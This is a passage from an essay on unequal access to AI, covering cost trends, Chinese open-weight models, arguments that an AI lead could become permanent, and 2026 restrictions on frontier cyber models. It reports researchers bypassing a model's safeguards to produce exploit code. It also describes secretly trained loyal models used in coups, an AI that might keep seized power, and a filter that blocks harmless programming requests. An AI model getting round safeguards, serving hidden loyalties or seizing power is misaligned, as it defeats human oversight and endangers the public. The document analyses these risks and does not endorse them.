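*The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate, with costs falling 5- to 10-fold a year, and Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* gives roughly the same range. In one of its examples, the cost of solving about 27% of a set of hard mathematics problems fell threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Even at that rate, the $1,000 task would cost $40 after two years.

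Most customers won't save as much as these figures suggest. The 13-fold estimate assumes that they always switch to the cheapest model that can do the job, but real users don't, as Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* points out in its account of the research. A company may have to rewrite instructions and repeat its checks each time it switches. A high test score also doesn't guarantee useful work, and a person may still have to review every answer. Prices may also have fallen partly because investors have covered large losses at AI companies, and that part of the fall could reverse.

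### Why the frontier stays scarce

Suppose a small charity can spend $10 on a task that AI can do today for $1,000. If the price falls to $6 in two years, the charity will be able to afford it, but by then the best model may do a new and more valuable task that also costs $1,000. The charity would have much better access to a fixed capability but be no closer to affording what the best model can do.

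Prices have followed a similar pattern. *The Price of Progress* finds that the cost of reaching any given test score has fallen, but the cost of running tests on the best models has stayed flat or risen. New models often spend longer on a problem before answering. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company may also be able to charge extra for a new level of capability until competitors reach it, though they didn't test this explanation. If it is right, the premium on each new capability is brief, but customers who always want the newest one keep paying it.

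Shortages of computing power add to the problem. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Demand appears to be growing much faster than supply, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). If demand grew tenfold while capacity grew 4.6-fold, suppliers that began with just enough capacity could meet only 46% of demand at the old price. They would have to raise prices, limit each customer's use, or turn some customers away.

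Developers also need the same chips to train their next models. A company that sells more access today may have to delay its own research, so it has a reason to serve the customers who pay the most per chip. This competition for chips limits access to older capabilities much less, because smaller models can provide them. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reported that models small enough for a home computer's graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. Someone who already owns such a card pays only for the electricity to run these models.

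### The same model, more agents

Two people who use the same model can still have very unequal access. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between whether someone can use an AI agent at all, how good the agent is, and how many agents they can run.

Suppose two companies are looking for a flaw in a piece of software, and each agent has a 10% chance of finding it. If the agents work independently, the chance that at least one of *n* agents succeeds is

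1 − 0.9ⁿ.

One agent has a 10% chance of finding the flaw, ten have a 65% chance and fifty have a more than 99% chance. If each agent costs $20 to run, a company that can spend $1,000 will almost certainly find the flaw, while one that can spend only $20 probably won't. If the first company wants to repair the flaw and the second wants to exploit it, the outcome depends on who finds it first, so a lower price per agent doesn't help the second company if the first runs more agents too.

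The formula exaggerates the benefit, because agents running the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Sharp and colleagues cite research in which returns fell steeply when agents were too similar, and other research in which varied groups did better than larger uniform ones. Several cheap agents can sometimes outperform a single expensive one, which helps people who can't afford frontier models.

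The quality of an agent also depends on which systems it can access. An agent that can search a private database, make payments or use a company's internal software can finish work that another agent can only give advice about. Banks, software companies and cloud providers control access to many of these systems, so they can become gatekeepers too. Sharp and colleagues expect broad access to basic agents but continued inequality in the most valuable uses. They also see ways agents could narrow older gaps, for example by filling in benefit forms for people who can't pay for professional help. Their paper is mostly a framework, and there is little direct evidence yet on how many agents different people run.

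### Use by country and income

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have all published figures on who uses AI, but each counts something different. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the number of ChatGPT users was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones, though rapid growth from a small base can still leave a large gap.

The same month, Anthropic published figures comparing each country's share of Claude use with its share of the world's working-age people. Israel's share of use was about seven times its share of working-age people, while India's was about a quarter. Where income per person was 1% higher, use per person was about 0.7% higher, so a country twice as rich would use Claude about 60% more per person.

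Microsoft estimated from its own software data that, in the second half of 2025, 24.7% of working-age people in the Global North, a group of mostly rich countries, had used a generative AI product, compared with 14.1% in the rest of the world. That gap is much narrower than Anthropic's figures imply. Anthropic's customers include many programmers, and its figures measure how much people use Claude, while Microsoft's measure only how many people use generative AI.

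Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its services in China, so their figures miss most AI use there. All three sets of figures are also about a year old. They support the broad conclusion that rich countries use AI more, but they can't show whether poorer countries get the same models or the same number of agents.

### American companies and Chinese models

Many American companies have found an alternative to the leading closed models in China. If buyers had no alternative, the developers of those closed models could set terms much as Bell did while its patents lasted. In August 2026, about 60% of the text that American customers sent through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, adds that American models can cost up to 30 times as much for the same amount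 of text.

OpenRouter's customers want to switch easily between models, so they may favor cheap ones more than most businesses do. But the service doesn't record what companies run on their own machines, and that use could be large. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China investigated and found that Chinese models are widely used across the American economy.

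Three companies described their use of Chinese models to the committees. Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. The models handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarize roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models on which it spent at least $5,000 each. Both companies said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The third, which owns the coding tool Cursor, built its own model on top of Kimi K2.5.

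These companies chose Chinese models for flexibility as well as price. They can retrain a downloaded model on their own data, and it can't disappear overnight the way two of Anthropic's models did in June 2026. Open models limit how much closed developers can charge for anything an open model does nearly as well, but they do much less for customers who need a frontier model.

The committees see a new dependence on Chinese models forming, and compare it to the Chinese telecommunications equipment that American networks later had to remove at great expense. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model built into a larger system could take six months. That makes switching harder, but the model's developer can't use it to cut DoorDash off or raise its bill. The larger risks are hidden security flaws and reliance on future versions. Uren finds the report vague about the flaws, and worries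 more that cheap Chinese models will take the market from American developers. Some buyers may also drop Chinese models for political reasons. Cursor, which SpaceX now owns, told the committees that it would explore phasing them out because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

The committees also concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models through distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of a stronger one. If distillation is as important as the committees believe, American companies could lengthen China's lag by blocking it. Moonshot's lead on a coding leaderboard suggests that Chinese developers can also do strong work of their own, but there is no reliable way to measure how much of their progress comes from distillation.

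### Will China keep releasing its best models?

Users of open-weight models depend heavily on China. According to Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, Chinese developers supply practically all of the world's up-to-date open language models. The Chinese government could end that supply, as could the developers if they found closed models more profitable. By April 2026, Alibaba was already keeping its best model closed, apparently for business reasons.

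In July, Reuters reported that Chinese officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). Later that month, President Xi Jinping called in one speech for more open-source AI and for AI that is secure and controllable. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government wants both and hadn't yet decided how to balance them.

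On October 16, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its export-control list. As ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reads the draft, a company would need a license to export the weights or core technology of a large model that met any one of three conditions:

- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it. No released Chinese model had reached this level, and the largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵.
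- It has at least 2 trillion parameters. Only four Chinese models did, including Kimi K3.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, safety or amount of use.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a narrower draft rule, limited to models trained on data that China considers important to its security or economy. It also reports that exports of open-source technology could get automatic licenses and that technology already public would be exempt. The draft might therefore change little for open-weight models, or it might give officials a convenient way to stop a release.

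On December 3, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer still described China's expanded export controls as a proposal in *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). A temporary duty to register exports took effect immediately, but its scope remained unsettled, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). By October 22, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad.

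According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), foreigners could keep using controlled models through apps and APIs. The draft would therefore mainly affect access through published weights, which a supplier can't withdraw. If Chinese companies responded by selling more services and publishing fewer weights, foreign customers would depend on them much as they now depend on American developers.

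China has safety reasons for such limits as well as commercial ones. In October the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organizations in 14 countries. The open-weight GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot reduced their newest models' ability to carry out attacks. Alibaba announced its latest flagship Qwen model in November without releasing the weights.

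Models that people have already downloaded would remain available whatever China decided. But if all new open releases stopped and closed models kept improving, open models would go from about four months behind to sixteen after a year. Developers elsewhere could release open models instead, though the House committees found no American open-weight model that matched the Chinese ones on both price and performance.

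## Arguments that an AI lead could become permanent

Open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed models in early 2026. If AI improves at a steady pace, that lag may be only an inconvenience. But if progress keeps accelerating, a four-month lag will leave the follower further and further behind in capability, because the leader will achieve more in that time. Some researchers think a lead in AI could therefore become permanent, unlike Britain's lead in textile machinery or Bell's in telephones.

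People who argue that an AI lead could become permanent point to two differences between AI and earlier technologies. AI can help with the research that improves AI, so a leader could use its AI to extend its lead directly, whereas a technology in Arthur's model pulls ahead only by attracting more users. AI might also replace the workers, officials and soldiers whose cooperation earlier leaders needed. British textile workers could take their skills to America, but a company that did all its work with AI would have no employees who could leave for a rival.

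### How a 10% lead could become elevenfold

Suppose a leading country starts with an output of 1.1 and a follower starts with 1. If both grow exponentially at the same rate, the leader stays exactly 10% ahead. But with advanced AI, a country could spend its output on chips and robots that do the work of people, and these would produce still more output. Its growth rate would then rise as its economy got bigger. In a simple version of this idea, output *Y* grows according to

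d*Y*/d*t* = 0.1*Y*²,

so an economy with an output of 1 grows at a rate of 10% per period, and one with an output of 2 grows at 20%. If output starts at *Y*₀, then after *t* periods it is

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − 0.1*Y*₀*t*).

After nine periods, the leader's output is 1.1/(1 − 0.99) = 110 and the follower's is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so a 10% lead has become an elevenfold lead. The table compares this with exponential growth and with growth whose rate falls as the economy gets bigger.

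| Growth per period | Leader after nine periods | Follower after nine periods | Leader's output relative to follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × √*Y* | 2.25 | 2.10 | 1.07 |
| 0.1 × *Y* | 2.71 | 2.46 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 × *Y*² | 110 | 10 | 11 |

Even in the last case, the follower stays 0.91 periods behind the leader. It takes that long to reach the leader's starting output, then grows along the same path. The formula also makes the leader's output infinite after about 9.1 periods, which is impossible, so growth has to slow down at some point. If nothing else changed, the follower would soon reach the same limit. To make the lead permanent, the leader would have to use its advantage while it lasted, for example by taking resources or stopping the follower from growing.

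### Is AI speeding up its own progress?

In a 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, the researcher Tom Davidson judged explosive economic growth by 2100 "plausible but far from certain". He considered several reasons for doubt. Growth of 30% a year would be unprecedented, discoveries seem to get harder to make, and a few tasks that AI can't do might hold up everything else.

The last problem also applies to AI research. Developers already use AI to write code and run experiments, but the share of the work AI does can be a misleading guide to how much it speeds up research. If AI did half the work on a project instantly, people would still have to do the other half, so the project would go only twice as fast. If AI did 90% of it instantly, the project would go ten times as fast. Experiments also need chips, and researchers can't get more of them just by thinking faster.

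AI capabilities have recently improved faster than before, but this isn't clear evidence that AI is improving itself. Tillman (2026), in the newsletter of the research group Forethought, thinks the likely cause is test-time scaling, which lets a model do more computing on each problem. Human researchers could have produced that speed-up without AI's help. Even if AI did double the speed of research, the squared rule would hold only if each improvement in AI kept raising the growth rate by enough to make up for discoveries getting harder.

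### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Davidson uses the squared rule in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay he describes as speculative. It considers what would happen after someone develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI and robots that can do both the mental and physical work people do. He notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

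Countries that trade with each other grow partly as a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if every country got AGI at once and the others traded among themselves, the others would outgrow the United States. A country or alliance therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else, and the United States and its allies together already have that much. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson suggests that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. A 25% share can't rise eightfold, but if the ratio of American output to everyone else's did, from one-third to eight-thirds, the American share would be 73%.

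The leader would also have to manage without foreign goods, or buy them on terms that preserved its lead. No country can make advanced chips alone. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. The leader's share of world output would stay the same, and its economy would soon recover if it doubled every year or faster. He thinks a gradual separation is more plausible.

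The weakest assumption in these arguments is that other countries couldn't copy the leader's technology. Even the graph that OpenAI published when it announced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, made similar systems easier to build. American companies would also compete to sell AI to factories in countries such as Germany, and the robots those factories built with it would be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that made the US richer. In the growth example, if copying cut the follower's lag from 0.91 periods to 0.1, the leader would be only about twice as large as the follower after nine periods.

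In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology. He thinks the most likely route is a US-led alliance that extends today's chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. Members might hesitate, because once the alliance had outgrown the rest of the world, some members could outgrow the others in the same way. A commenter on the LessWrong version replies that leaks and spying would fall sharply once AI did the research, since no human would know the secrets. That may be right about theft, but customers could still copy the technology by taking apart a robot or training their own models on an AI's answers.

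Even a leader with 90% of world output would eventually run out of new technologies to discover, and the others could then catch up. Davidson thinks the leader might avoid this by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so a leader that collected most of the rest could keep its lead without inventing anything more. It is unclear whether a country with 60% of world output could claim much more than 60% of those resources, especially if other countries expected it to try.

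Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. If it acquired $1 trillion worth of factories and machines that doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion worth after nine months, compared with roughly $400 trillion for the rest of the world. He originally expected each doubling to take about a year, so that overtaking the world would take almost nine years, but he later came to think faster doubling was more plausible. The company would also need a monopoly on frontier AI. In May 2026, four American developers were too close together for any of them to have one.

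### Seizing power with AI

A leader could also try to take power directly. Coups have usually needed many people's help. In August 1991, a coup in Moscow collapsed within days, partly because soldiers wouldn't storm the parliament. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove the need for this help.

Davidson and colleagues describe several ways a person or small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the head of state. Someone at an AI company might secretly train models to be loyal to that person, and the government might then use those models without knowing about the loyalty. Or a few people might have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend giving several groups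 access to the most powerful systems, so that each can check the others. This is a safety argument for wider access, but only for selected institutions, not the general public.

A plan to seize power with AI depends on the AI being both powerful and obedient. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* points out that the plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power and couldn't easily use people to control it, so the AI might keep the power for itself. Most of these plans also require armies and governments to hand over a great deal of work to AI first. Before that handover, legislators would have time to require, for example, that military AI refuse illegal orders.

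### Making power last

Dictators die, and their successors often change course. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AI could preserve an institution's goals for much longer. The philosopher William MacAskill summarizes and extends their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025).

Suppose a government wants to make its constitution permanent. It trains an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, and puts it in charge of police and military robots. It stores copies of the AGI in several places in case someone destroys one. As the working copies learn and change, the government reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to being able to ask the long-dead framers of the US Constitution what they meant.

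A government would first have to know how to give an AI a goal that it would apply correctly in unforeseen situations. If the government got the goal slightly wrong, the AI would preserve the mistake too. The government would also need protection from foreign attack. MacAskill thinks this protection could come from one country dominating the world, or from weapons that made defense much easier than attack.

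He argues that history is a poor guide because the usual causes of change could disappear. Leaders might live indefinitely or design successors who shared their values. Society might also discover nearly everything there is to discover. The old cable companies lost their dominance when radio gave customers an alternative, but a gatekeeper would face no such threat if nothing were left to invent.

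A government doesn't need all of these technologies at the start. MacAskill's idea of "lock-in escape velocity" is that a government might secure its power for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. Whether this works depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. If the government has a 90% chance of surviving each stage, its chance of surviving the first seven, or 1,270 years, is

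0.9⁷ ≈ 48%,

and it will almost certainly fall eventually. But if the risk starts at 10% and halves at every stage, the government has about an 81% chance of never losing power. MacAskill gives reasons to expect the risk to fall, such as better surveillance and forecasting, but there is no way yet to estimate how fast.

### How slowly people adopt AI

All of these scenarios require AI to move from laboratories into factories, armies and governments. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's presentation of work with fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, separates invention, innovation and diffusion. For example, researchers invented large language models, companies used them to make code editors, and people then had to learn what they could do with the editors. A high test score shows that the invention has improved, but not that anyone has a useful product.

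Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to run decades behind what the technology can do wherever mistakes are dangerous, because organizations and regulators take time to adapt. If they are right, no country could go from a quarter of world output to more than half in a few years, and others would have time to copy the leader. The blogger oliviahelens replies in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that a slow transformation can still be unlike any earlier one.

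Slow diffusion is a better objection to the claim that an AI leader would quickly dominate the economy than to the claim that it would make rapid progress internally, because an AI company can start using a new model the day it finishes training. Slow diffusion also doesn't guarantee equal access, since Comin and Mestieri found that gaps in use can grow even as technologies arrive sooner.

### Can developers with small budgets catch up?

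Spending more on training improves a model, but by less and less. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that this will eventually let "meek" models, those with small budgets, come close to the best ones. They measure a model by its loss, or how badly it predicts text, and use the formula

loss = 1.7 + 1070*C*^(−0.155),

where *C* is the number of operations used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. No model can get below 1.7, because text is partly unpredictable. Each tenfold increase in *C* removes about 30% of the remaining loss above that floor.

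Suppose two developers each start by spending $1,000. Better chips and algorithms make each dollar go about 3.9 times as far every year for both developers. One also multiplies its spending by 3.6 each year, while the other keeps spending $1,000. Under the formula, the gap in loss between their models peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years. After ten years, the gap has fallen to 0.09, even though the first developer now spends about $340 million.

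The evidence for this is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that cheap models had been catching up quickly with the best ones on a test of general knowledge. But when they compared models by size, a rough guide to training cost, the gap seemed steady or growing. They also doubt that the formula applies to models that learn by trial and error or from AI-generated data, since these can go beyond imitating human text.

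The two developers in this example also benefit equally from better algorithms. The growth argument depends on nearly the opposite assumption, that a leader's AI makes discoveries and the leader keeps them to itself. If leading companies publish less and do more of their research with their own AI, small developers will catch up more slowly than the formula predicts.

### Tasks with and without a ceiling

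*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown et al., 2026) shows that a small difference in loss might matter a great deal or not at all, depending on whether the value of a task has a ceiling. The paper uses the example of two software engineers. One checks an AI's work every few hours and wants fewer mistakes, so the best possible result is 100% accuracy. The other wants the AI to finish the longest possible task with an acceptable chance of success, and there may be no limit to how long a useful task can be.

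In the following example, a task succeeds only if the AI gets every step right. The leader's error rate falls a hundredfold and the follower's falls tenfold.

| | Error rate per step | Success on a ten-step task | Longest task with a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, before | 0.1% | 99.0% | 693 steps |
| Follower, before | 1% | 90.4% | 69 steps |
| Leader, after | 0.001% | 99.99% | 69,314 steps |
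| Follower, after | 0.1% | 99.0% | 693 steps |

Both engineers are using the same two models. The first sees the gap between the models shrink from almost nine percentage points to one, while the second sees the leader go from handling tasks 10 times as long as the follower's to 100 times as long.

Fogelson and colleagues prove that when performance on a task has a ceiling, the gap between two developers always closes in the long run, even if one's computing power grows exponentially faster than the other's. Without a ceiling, the gap usually stays open or grows. Suppose an ability rises by one point for every tenfold increase in computing power. If the leader's computing power grows a hundredfold a year and the follower's grows tenfold, the leader's advantage grows by one point a year. The gap closes only if the ability grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm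 of computing power.

A chess program on a cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so a better program adds almost nothing for someone who only wants to beat people. But when two programs play each other, the stronger one still has an advantage.

Some dangerous abilities probably have a threshold. Once a model can reliably guide a novice through making a weapon, a smarter model may add little to the danger. Restricting the best models would then delay the spread of that ability but not prevent it, as long as chips and algorithms kept improving for everyone else. Other abilities, such as breaking into many computers at once, may keep growing as models improve, so the leader could keep its advantage.

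Fogelson and colleagues warn that gaps can grow for a long time before they close. This limits the meek-models argument as a reply to Davidson and MacAskill, who think a leader could turn a temporary advantage into something permanent, such as control of an army. Small developers would have to catch up before that happened.

### What AI experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey of 272 AI experts in 37 countries on 24 risks. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. One risk was power centralization, meaning that AI concentrates power and resources among those who own or can access powerful systems.

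Participants who knew about the risk of power centralization gave it, on average, an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies continued as they were, and an 11% chance with practical and cost-effective precautions. When all participants chose their top three concerns, 23.5% included power centralization, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. One participant called it perhaps the most persistent risk, because whoever develops AI is often best placed to collect the benefits.

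These figures are opinions, and they don't measure the chance of permanent lock-in. Catastrophic harm could mean over a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, or comparable damage to something like democracy, so a participant could have been thinking of a recoverable financial loss. The power centralization category also included the unfair distribution of AI's benefits. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried about AI, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Participants also disagreed more about power centralization than about risks such as cybercrime, where they had past cases to consider.

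## Restrictions on access to frontier AI models in 2026

Most arguments that an AI lead could become permanent assume that the leader can keep others from using its best systems. In 2026, two leading American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, withheld some of their most capable models from the public. In June, the US government also barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models.

Most of these restrictions concerned cybersecurity. A model that can find flaws in software can help the software's owner fix them or help a criminal exploit them, and both developers wanted owners to have a head start.

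### Project Glasswing

On April 7 Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it did not plan to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic expected other developers to build equally capable models soon and worried that some would be careless with them.

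Anthropic chose 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. It also admitted more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, and offered up to $100 million in free use. Volunteers who maintain open-source software could apply through an existing program. Anthropic gave other customers no date for access. It wanted to develop safeguards that could block the most dangerous requests, then release models of similar ability widely.

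People outside the program still benefited from it. When a partner fixes a security flaw in a web browser, everyone who updates the browser is safer. But a hospital that runs custom software gains nothing from a scan of somebody else's code. Some partners also sell security services, so a competitor without the model could lose customers to them.

On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, health care and communications. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. By then the first partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws, and checking, reporting and repairing them had become the slowest step, so wider access would not have led directly to more repairs. But Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledges that hundreds of thousands of organizations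 and researchers will probably need the most advanced tools. About 200 organizations had access, which is at most one in a thousand of that number.

Anthropic still had no formal application process for Mythos models. Organizations had spent two months lobbying the company for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

### Which governments could test the model

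Anthropic also decided which governments could examine Mythos Preview. Britain's AI Security Institute tested it in April and found a significant improvement over earlier models, but couldn't say whether the model could break into well-defended systems. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, Politico asked eight national cybersecurity agencies elsewhere in Europe about their contact with Anthropic. Only Germany's confirmed that it was in talks, and it had not been able to test the model.

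The Decoder attributes the difference mainly to expertise. The British institute had more than 100 technical staff, could pay above normal government rates, and had already tested at least 16 models. The European Union's AI Office had more than 125 staff but had struggled to fill important positions. The Decoder doubts that Anthropic was unwilling to cooperate, because the company had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for AI developers.

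Withholding the model also weakened the EU's legal position. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the EU's AI Act, told Politico that the EU had been sidelined because Anthropic had not put the model on the market, where it would have faced binding obligations. EU guidelines, however, treat some internal uses of a model as placing it on the market. Still, a government that regulates products when they go on sale has less power over a model that a foreign company shares privately with a few partners.

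NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly got access in the June 2 expansion, eight weeks after the first partners. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) attributes this to the Financial Times. ENISA lost its access within three weeks.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI sold its best model to the public but had it refuse many security requests, and relaxed the refusals for customers it had vetted. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), published on May 7, describes three levels of access. Ordinary customers got GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. Vetted defenders got the same model with fewer refusals, so they could, for example, analyze malware or check that a security fix worked. A smaller group that protected critical infrastructure got GPT-5.5-Cyber, which also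 helped with authorized practice attacks.

OpenAI intended GPT-5.5-Cyber to refuse fewer security requests than GPT-5.5, not to be much better at hacking. Unvetted customers could therefore use OpenAI's best model for nearly everything except security, while Anthropic's customers could not use Mythos Preview even for tasks unrelated to security.

OpenAI also admitted far more people. That month it launched Daybreak, a broader program of models and tools for defenders, and said that its vetting program already covered hundreds of organizations and thousands of individuals. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches 'Daybreak' to Help Build Secure By Design Software* (2026) quotes one commentator who also saw a commercial purpose, a bid to "own the security developer toolchain". A program can both help defenders and benefit the company commercially, because defenders who build their routines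 around one company's tools become harder for a rival to win over.

### The June 2 executive order

Until June, the companies had made these choices themselves, though both had consulted US officials. On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order that gave the government a possible role in choosing who gets a new model first. Lawyers at the firm Skadden explain the process in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026):

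- Within 60 days, or by August 1, federal agencies were to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency would use it to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models".
- The developer of a covered model could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it more widely.
- The developer would then release it to "trusted partners" that it had chosen together with the government.

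Developers could decline to take part, and the order states that nothing in it authorizes mandatory licensing or approval of new models. But Levi and colleagues warn that those that decline might find it harder to win government contracts. Developers had some warning of the order, because its text was almost identical to a draft that Politico had published on May 22, according to Pompilio (2026) in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*.

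The order could widen access as well as delay it. It told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models, and few of these organizations would have been on a list of the world's most critical software companies. Ordinary customers would wait up to 30 days, plus however long the trusted partners had the model to themselves. Levi and colleagues mention no limit on that second period. Because the test is classified, outsiders would find it hard to check why a particular model was covered.

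### The June 12 directive

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. The public version, Claude Fable 5, had safeguards that passed risky requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic set these safeguards to err on the side of caution and expected them to activate in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some of the safeguards removed, went only to a small group of Glasswing partners.

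Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Foreign nationals could use the models only under an export license, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

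Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality right away, so it turned off both models for everyone the same day. As with the encryption controls of the 1990s, a rule aimed at foreigners left Americans with a weaker product too. Customers lost access to the frontier but could still use Anthropic's older models, which gave them roughly the capability they had had a week earlier.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objects that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company later learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. In one case, the model also produced code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Amazon had reason to examine the model closely because it was a Glasswing partner and resold Anthropic's models through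 its cloud service.

Anthropic replied that the method revealed nothing special. In its own tests, weaker models found the same flaws, including one open-weight model from China, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. It argued that no developer can make safeguards impossible to evade, so applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a legal process with clear, public rules.

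Anthropic's account of these events is the most detailed, but the company had an obvious interest in showing that the problem was minor. It had also been fighting the administration since March, when the defense secretary labeled the company a risk to the military's supply chain and Anthropic sued. This is not proof that the dispute led to the June directive. It was reasonable for officials to investigate the concern, because a method that exposes a small flaw in the safeguards may lead someone to a larger one.

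### Who kept access, and who got it back first

The directive covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but did not mention the older Mythos Preview, so some early partners could keep using it. Cisco and Dragos, an American company that protects industrial equipment, confirmed that they still had access. ENISA was cut off. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) concluded that the export rule determined who kept access and that merit had little to do with it.

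On June 26 the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The group reportedly had about 100 members (Engadget, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, 2026). Fable 5 was still unavailable to everyone (Constantin, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*, 2026). The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first, which suggests that officials trusted their knowledge of the users more than they trusted the safeguards.

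The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Foreign Glasswing partners waited longer for Mythos 5 while Anthropic worked out with the government whom to readmit. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that he was lifting the controls because the company had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models.

According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The company promised officials early access to future models that would significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with staff to help test them and computing power for government research. It also began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and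 others for rating the severity of safeguard failures. Under that scale, a method would rate as minor if people could already do the same thing with weaker models.

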